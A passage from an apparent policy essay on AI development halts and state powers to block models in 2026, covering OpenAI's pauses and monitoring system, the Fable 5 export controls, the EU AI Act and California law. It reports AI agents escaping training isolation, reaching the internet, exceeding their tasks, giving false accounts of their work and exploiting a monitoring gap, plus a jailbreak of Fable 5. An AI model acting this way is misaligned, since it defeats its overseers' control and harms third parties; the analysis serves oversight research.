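OpenAI had some evidence for its confidence. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would instead break into the surrounding security systems, which it had left as bait, much as the agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

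Other tests were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that the victim will later install. Both sets of results could be right, since a model can respect limits in one setting and ignore them in another. OpenAI's tests alone therefore could not establish that Astra would stay within its limits everywhere.

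OpenAI has not said how much the August halts cost. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the extra computation, and that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

### The halt from 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September a model in training got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then halted all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Work on less capable models could continue.

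OpenAI said it called the halt because a safety case had failed. The case for running the training depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitors noticing if it did. The model did reach it, and the monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but the company no longer had grounds to believe that its network restrictions worked. Other training runs presumably relied on similar restrictions, which is a good reason to stop them too.

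OpenAI decided to resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own systems in further tests. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training process had correctly penalised the model for what it did.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* explains how OpenAI met the conditions. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research systems and succeeded, finding unknown flaws in widely used software, moving between systems and reaching the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, cut frontier training off from the live internet and resumed on 1 October. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route.

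The halt is usually said to have lasted 11 days, counting from 20 September. The wider halt may have been shorter, because OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. That may only be the day the halt became public.

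OpenAI again did not say which person or committee made the decision, and it published no figure for any losses beyond the lost days. It told Condon that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

While that halt was still in force, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model separate from the one that had reached the chatbot. The model, a successor to August's Astra, was due in October. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September, because in tests the model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done and went beyond the tasks users had authorised.

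Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off in OpenAI's attempt to fix what it calls laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Astra was more persistent, but a persistent model is also more likely to continue when it should stop to ask.

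OpenAI stopped the model's release, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the model as a starting point for more reinforcement learning and later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI gave up the launch on the eve of its annual developer conference, and Anthropic launched a new model the same day. Jain explained the decision publicly, but OpenAI has not disclosed who made it or what score on which test would have allowed the release.

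### Which halts the framework required

OpenAI had a written rule behind some of these decisions and not others.

| Decision | Closest rule already in writing | Did the rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause work on Astra that fell short of the new security controls | A model forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development | Yes |
| Pause reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks | The same rule, but only for models near the Critical level | Perhaps for Astra, not for the others |
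| Hold back the largest run until 28 August | The same rule, since OpenAI was holding back runs for future versions of Astra | Probably |
| Stop the run that reached the internet | Staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | Probably, and sooner |
| Halt all training of the most capable models in September | OpenAI reviews safeguards that are not working as expected | A review, but not clearly a halt |
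| Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release | Unclear |

The August decision about Astra comes closest to a stopping criterion in practice. OpenAI had defined the Critical level more than a year earlier, tested a model against it and stopped some work because of the result. It acted when it could not rule out Critical ability, which put the burden of proof on the claim that Astra was safe to develop as before.

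Even so, OpenAI did less than its framework requires on the strictest reading. The framework calls for a halt to "further development" until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text does not specify them and gives examples only for the High level. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the parts of Astra's development that failed its new controls. It could reply that these controls were the missing specification, and that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on OpenAI's own interpretation of its rule.

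The framework is less closely connected to GPT-6.1 Astra, because its thresholds are based on a model's capabilities and the problem here was the model's behavior. Honesty matters under the framework only as part of the safeguards for a model with dangerous capabilities. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as skilled at hacking as its predecessor, its deceptiveness would have weakened the case that it was safe to release. OpenAI did not publicly give that reason and instead cited an alignment standard that it has not published.

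A discretionary halt can be the better decision because companies cannot write rules for failures they do not expect. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a model built for very long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. A company that stopped only when a model crossed a listed threshold would not have paused access. However, outsiders cannot tell when a company should have made a discretionary halt but did not.

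### Safety cases, alerts and the central stop

OpenAI's process for stopping individual pieces of work, built since the summer, is more detailed than its rules for stopping a whole model. Before a job runs, researchers must register it with a central system called Control Room, and any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet make these safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. Its guidelines of 29 September call them "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Among other things, they recommend tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since a model that does might behave well only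 during the test. They also recommend setting thresholds that block further progress.

OpenAI reviews a model's safety before staff use it and again before release, and the evidence that matters changes as the model passes these reviews. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet trust the model to behave. Staff then give the model wider access to the internet and company systems, so safety depends more on its alignment. OpenAI is vague about how independent these reviews are, writing that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

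While a job runs, automated detectors examine the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which study the model's reasoning and actions. If these systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Under the rule OpenAI published in August, those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

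A month later, OpenAI appears not to have followed this rule. When the model reached the internet on 20 September, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert was of the most serious kind, they missed their deadline by about two hours.

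Control Room addresses the mechanical half of that failure. Each time a job requests output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run. Once someone withdraws permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. This works even if the job is faulty or hostile, because the job does not have to shut itself down.

The failure was also partly human, and a faster switch does not fix that part. CIOL points out that the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system orders the stop. OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used Control Room or how many stops followed false alarms. If false alarms are frequent, staff who have repeatedly halted expensive work for nothing may become slower to do it again.

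OpenAI tested the new monitoring system by replaying the records of the July breach, its worst known case. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. If staff had taken the full 30 minutes to decide and Control Room another 35 seconds, the agents would have stopped about an hour after their escape, and even a response as slow as September's would have stopped them before the break-in.

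The replay is encouraging but not a fair test, because OpenAI designed the new system after studying that breach. A future model might cause damage within minutes or hide its intentions from the monitors. The September incident is better evidence in one respect, because the monitors caught it even though it was new.

### Whether the halts show that self-regulation works

OpenAI's record in these months supports the view that a company can restrain itself. No regulator ordered the halts. The company delayed a model it badly wanted to sell, withheld another and stopped its most important training while at least one competitor saw no reason to slow down. It also disclosed embarrassing failures, including its confusion on 20 September. The managers who made these decisions knew the systems well and could act within days, which a government agency might have struggled to do.

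Outside pressure may partly explain the halts. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks, and California later sued it over the July breach. A company in that position has legal and commercial reasons to stop for a while, even if its managers think the danger is small. The halts are therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would respond to an equally serious danger that nobody outside had noticed.

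The opposing view is that OpenAI chose when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again, and that the last choice is the most troubling. A visible accident makes stopping easy to justify, but the evidence for resuming is technical and mostly secret, and each further day of a halt costs the company money and could let a competitor overtake it. In both August and September, OpenAI wrote the conditions for resuming, ran the tests and judged the results. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October.

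On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had resumed three weeks before the report. The repairs may well have been complete by the time it resumed, but nobody independent had confirmed that.

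There is also no public list of halts that OpenAI considered and rejected. If staff had asked for five pauses and the leadership had granted three, outsiders would see only those three and might conclude that the system worked. Comparing the leadership's decisions with the advisory group's recommendations would show whether any halts were rejected, but the framework does not require OpenAI to publish those recommendations in full.

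In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that judged whether its models posed catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each area of risk now report to Jain. The assessments may be just as good under this arrangement, but that depends on how free those leaders are to deliver bad news.

The halts show that OpenAI will accept delays of a few weeks for safety. They are poor evidence that it would accept a delay of a year, or abandon a model that it could not make safe. None of the halts forced it to make either choice, because each time it found repairs that satisfied it or had an older model to sell.

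### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees and outside evaluators could correct the leadership's judgement if they were free to disagree with it. The framework lets any employee report a suspected violation and ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI decides whether a model needs outside testing, and evaluators cannot block a release.

On 9 October, eight days after training resumed, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

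The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that holds dangerous models has good reason to control what information leaves the company, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. Without the investigation's findings or the messages to METR, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced its rules fairly. There is also no public evidence that the three had opposed the decision to resume training or to release a particular model, so the case does not show that OpenAI overruled them on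 a halt in the way that managers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, overruled their engineers before the shuttle Challenger was lost.

The dismissals could still affect later decisions. Evaluators such as METR depend on staff to explain how the safeguards work and where they might fail. If employees are unsure which conversations could get them fired, they may answer only the questions they are asked, and evaluators will rarely ask about a weakness they don't know exists. OpenAI could reduce this risk by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and letting evaluators report directly to the board, which can reverse the chief executive's decisions.

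## Government powers to block a model

OpenAI didn't need a regulator's permission for any of its halts in 2026, or to restart afterwards. But governments can stop a model that its developer wants to sell. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release. Ten days before that, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI.

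### What order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled because an earlier draft might have got in the way of the US lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

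The final text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

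All of this is voluntary. The order provides that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. A model that crosses the NSA's capability threshold becomes eligible for inspection, but the developer has no duty to stop. The order does not set out what happens if the inspectors find a model too dangerous. It covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

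The administration finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public does not know which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, may see the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

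Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, but this does not justify keeping the whole process secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computation or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A columnist at Semafor thinks the administration has little to hide because it has not yet worked out how to evaluate these models. In November, however, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

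### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations, for use in defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Prompted this way, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

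On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

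Lutnick relied on export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

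The department can impose such a requirement on one company through a private "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

The legal basis was uncertain. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also treated remote access as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that people who use software over the internet without receiving its code are not receiving an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when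 its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

The America First Policy Institute, which supports the decision, says officials feared that foreign military intelligence services could use the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

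The evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous was thin. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including an older and much smaller one, could write the same attack code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. In the government's defence, officials had to decide before anyone had finished these tests. The same safeguards also kept the public from using the much greater abilities of Mythos 5, and a trick that exposes minor flaws might lead to one that exposes serious ones.

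On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. According to DW, he lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

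The government never published a test for imposing or lifting the controls. In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the controls, so it is not neutral, but the lack of criteria would be a problem for any developer. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

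The customer was Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on that argument. The Export Control Reform Act would also limit a later challenge, because it exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger could mainly claim that the department had no such power at all or violated the Constitution.

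Export controls could also apply before a model is released. The letter barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the models, so the department was in effect regulating internal deployment. Mayer Brown notes that, on a broad reading, a company might need a licence for foreign employees to develop or maintain its AI systems. The Center for AI Safety suggests in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that a government willing to block a model because of its hacking skill might also forbid companies from fully automating AI development.

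### GPT-5.6 and the claim of licensing

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI wrote that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

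Technology journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the OpenAI case that the government was not singling out Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) notes that its author had predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order. Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, also calls the result a de facto licensing system. He argues at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that several steps together amount to such a system, though no single step created it.

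Under an ordinary licensing system, a developer is legally required to get permission and faces a penalty for going ahead without it. Anthropic came under such a requirement on 12 June, after it had released its models. OpenAI sought approval before its release, though no published rule required it to.

The threat of a forced withdrawal can still make a request hard to refuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a limited release would cost a company $50 million in lost sales and a forced withdrawal would cost it $1 billion. The company would lose less on average by complying if refusing raised the chance of a withdrawal by more than 5 percentage points. OpenAI could reasonably have expected a larger increase than that after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

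Conner's description therefore fits June and July well, because the government decided when two of the three leading US developers could sell their best models. It is harder to tell whether it fits the period since August, because the framework is secret and no refusals under it are publicly known. Developers can still release open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly does not restrict such models after release.

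The arrangement is harsher than licensing in one respect. A regulator normally needs grounds to revoke a licence, which protects the holder, but Anthropic received no such protection when Lutnick lifted the controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and operates after the fact.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

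The Commerce Department thought Anthropic's restrictions on its users were too weak, but the Pentagon had already objected to the restrictions the company wanted to place on the US military. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label can shut a supplier out of government contracts, and the Atlantic Council notes that the government usually reserves it for foreign adversaries.

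The Pentagon issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws, and courts have ruled differently on them. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The other was issued under a procurement law that sends challenges directly to an appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic contested it in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). On 25 September, that court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

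Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court did not order Anthropic to supply a model for uses it opposes. A developer can still refuse, but it may lose much more than one contract. Refusing may also change little, because the government can go to another supplier. According to Conner, OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. The White House has since written its position into NSPM-11, the June memorandum that forbids vendors from switching off AI systems that national security agencies depend on.

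### The request to pause cryptography research

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some encryption systems, which protect bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. The NSA and two other government offices added that recent advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

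Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The request may have been narrower, since HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says the agency asked them to confine the work to small teams that coordinate closely with it. No legal order behind the request has become public.

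The companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December but did not announce a pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that they had restricted internal access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks. These steps partly meet the narrower version of the request.

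Both sides have a reasonable case. Defenders cannot replace weak encryption until someone knows it is weak. But the companies expect to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. Anyone who stole a working attack before then could use it against many unprotected systems. The dispute also limits Conner's argument, because two companies apparently received a government request and did not fully comply. They may have felt freer to do so because they were not waiting for permission to sell a product.

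### Powers fixed in law

European Union lawmakers have set out in advance a power to remove a model from sale. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has especially powerful capabilities, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since 2 August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

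The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it may request that a developer restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, but would not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

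Acting against Fable 5 overnight would have been harder for the Commission than it was for Lutnick. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. If the Commission's evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", it can require the developer to reduce the risk. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same things would have counted against such a concern. The Commission must also hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

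This procedure protects developers from arbitrary decisions but could be too slow for a fast-moving danger. Article 93 lets the Commission block a model, but the Act sets no level of risk at which it must do so. The power covers only the European market, so a company could withdraw a model there and continue to train it, or use it internally, in California. There is no public sign that the Commission has used the power in its first four months.

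California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state no power to block a model. Its strictest rules apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks of using models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

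A developer must also follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does not. This could make a company's voluntary promise to stop legally binding. But the company can weaken the promise first, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

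| Power | What triggers it | What the authority can do | Who can prevent or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Officials' judgement of a national security risk | Forbid foreign access without a licence | The president, or a court with limited grounds for review |
| Order 14409 | A classified threshold for skill at cyberattacks | Examine the model if the developer agrees | The developer, by declining |
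| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission's view that action is necessary and appropriate | Have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU | The EU's courts |
| California's SB 53 | Amounts of computation and revenue | Require disclosure and seek penalties, but not block the model | The state's courts |

OpenAI wants Congress to adopt SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois as a national standard that would override state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, so that it can evaluate frontier models and measure how far AI is improving itself. Better measurement would help anyone deciding whether to order a halt, but copying SB 53 would not give any official the power to do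 so.

### What California's lawsuit can do

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July breach of Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

A lawsuit can force OpenAI to hand over internal records, which might show what its managers knew before the breach. If the state wins, a court could impose penalties or issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. For example, a judge might forbid OpenAI to test its models' hacking skills without stronger isolation. Such an injunction would work as a veto over future projects, although the judge would have to rely on experts from both sides to write it. The two sides could also settle, with OpenAI agreeing to outside monitoring.

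The prospect of being sued can make a company more careful. This works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and the company is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. The company would have a financial reason to go ahead if it expected a $2 billion profit, even though the public would bear most of the risk.

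### Proposals to move the decision

A licensing body would require developers to get permission in advance, as nuclear regulators do for reactors. In 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Depending on the law, a developer might need a licence to start a large training run, use a model internally or release it. The developer would bear the burden of proof, and the agency could refuse a licence.

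A single licensing body would also reduce the unilateralist's curse. In the example from the first section, at least one of five companies wrongly goes ahead with a harmful project 58% of the time. If a regulator that is as accurate as each company, and whose errors are independent of theirs, must also approve the project, the rate falls to about 9% (0.58 × 0.16). But the regulator would also wrongly block 16% of good projects.

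In the United States, a mandatory system would probably need a new law. A second article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme that had no plausible basis in statute. A law might also have to protect free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing of them.

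Conner proposes that Congress let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to override the decision. This would be narrower than a permanent licensing system. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The pending Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act are early attempts to address some of these issues.

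Other proposals would ban certain systems worldwide. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits that no AI system or developer may cross. Possible limits include bans on AI that copies itself without permission and on AI control of nuclear weapons. With less than a month left, governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement.

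Red lines are absolute bans, but governments would still need a common test for when a system has crossed one. Suppose a model copies itself in 1 of 1,000 laboratory trials, and only after testers have removed its safeguards. Some governments would call that a violation, and others would call it a successful safety test.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public support for developing it and "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign.

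The ban would apply before training and place the full burden of proof on those who want to build. But the statement is one sentence long and does not specify who would decide whether its conditions had been met. Few people would call it a consensus if 70% of experts thought superintelligence safe and 30% expected a catastrophe, yet some minority will object to almost any technology. Public support could be measured by a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, in one country or in all of them.

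Before training a model, developers can only forecast its abilities, so a workable ban would also need a substitute test, such as a limit on computation or on automated AI research.

### Expertise, political misuse and foreign competition

Opponents of a government veto doubt that officials know enough to use it well. The Fable 5 episode supports their view if Anthropic's tests correctly showed that the reported technique gave attackers nothing new. A regulator also cannot easily hire people whom AI companies pay far more. Anthropic has promised to place its own technical staff alongside government evaluators and to give the evaluators computing power. This would help, but it would also make the regulator depend on a company it is supposed to judge.

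If the government cannot block a model, the decision stays with developers, who know more about the model but profit from releasing it. Officials may also have secret intelligence about attackers that no company has. A regulator can notice that a developer's safety case lacks evidence without being able to build a frontier model, especially if the developer has to prove that the model is safe. That argument does not apply to the June order to Anthropic, because the government acted first and Anthropic then had to show that its model was safe.

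A second fear is that a president would use the veto against political opponents. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a model when the president's family has invested in its competitor. The James Madison Institute warns that officials whose approval a company needs to earn revenue can extract concessions, including control over what a model can say. Transformer suspected that the order against Anthropic was retaliation in the company's feud with the administration. The restriction of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is evidence against retaliation but doesn't rule it out, because an official can have both a genuine concern and a grudge.

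Published criteria, short time limits and quick access to a court would make misuse harder. None of these protections applied in June. Refusing to pass a licensing law does not remove the danger of misuse, because the government can already use export controls without these protections. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes an administration that opposes regulation but shapes the industry by intervening in individual companies. A law could narrow that discretion if it also limited the use of export controls for the same purpose.

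Critics also argue that a veto would mostly help China. In *What Are Frontier AI Models*, the think tank Third Way warns that punitive oversight would drive innovation elsewhere and give China momentum. A US rule would not stop a Chinese developer from releasing an equally dangerous model, and the August framework does not try to. Export controls could not recall such a model either. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that these controls work only where officials can track physical goods. Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

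How much a veto would shrink the United States' lead over China depends on how long each halt lasts and what it stops. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. A 30-day review of a finished model need not shrink that lead, because the developer can train the next model in the meantime. A two-year ban on training would erase it unless China also stopped. American restrictions on access to advanced chips would at best delay Chinese developers. A long prohibition would therefore need an agreement with China and a way for each country to check the other's large data centres. The red-lines campaign asks for verifiable limits for this reason, but governments would still have to set up the inspections.

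## Pathogen research

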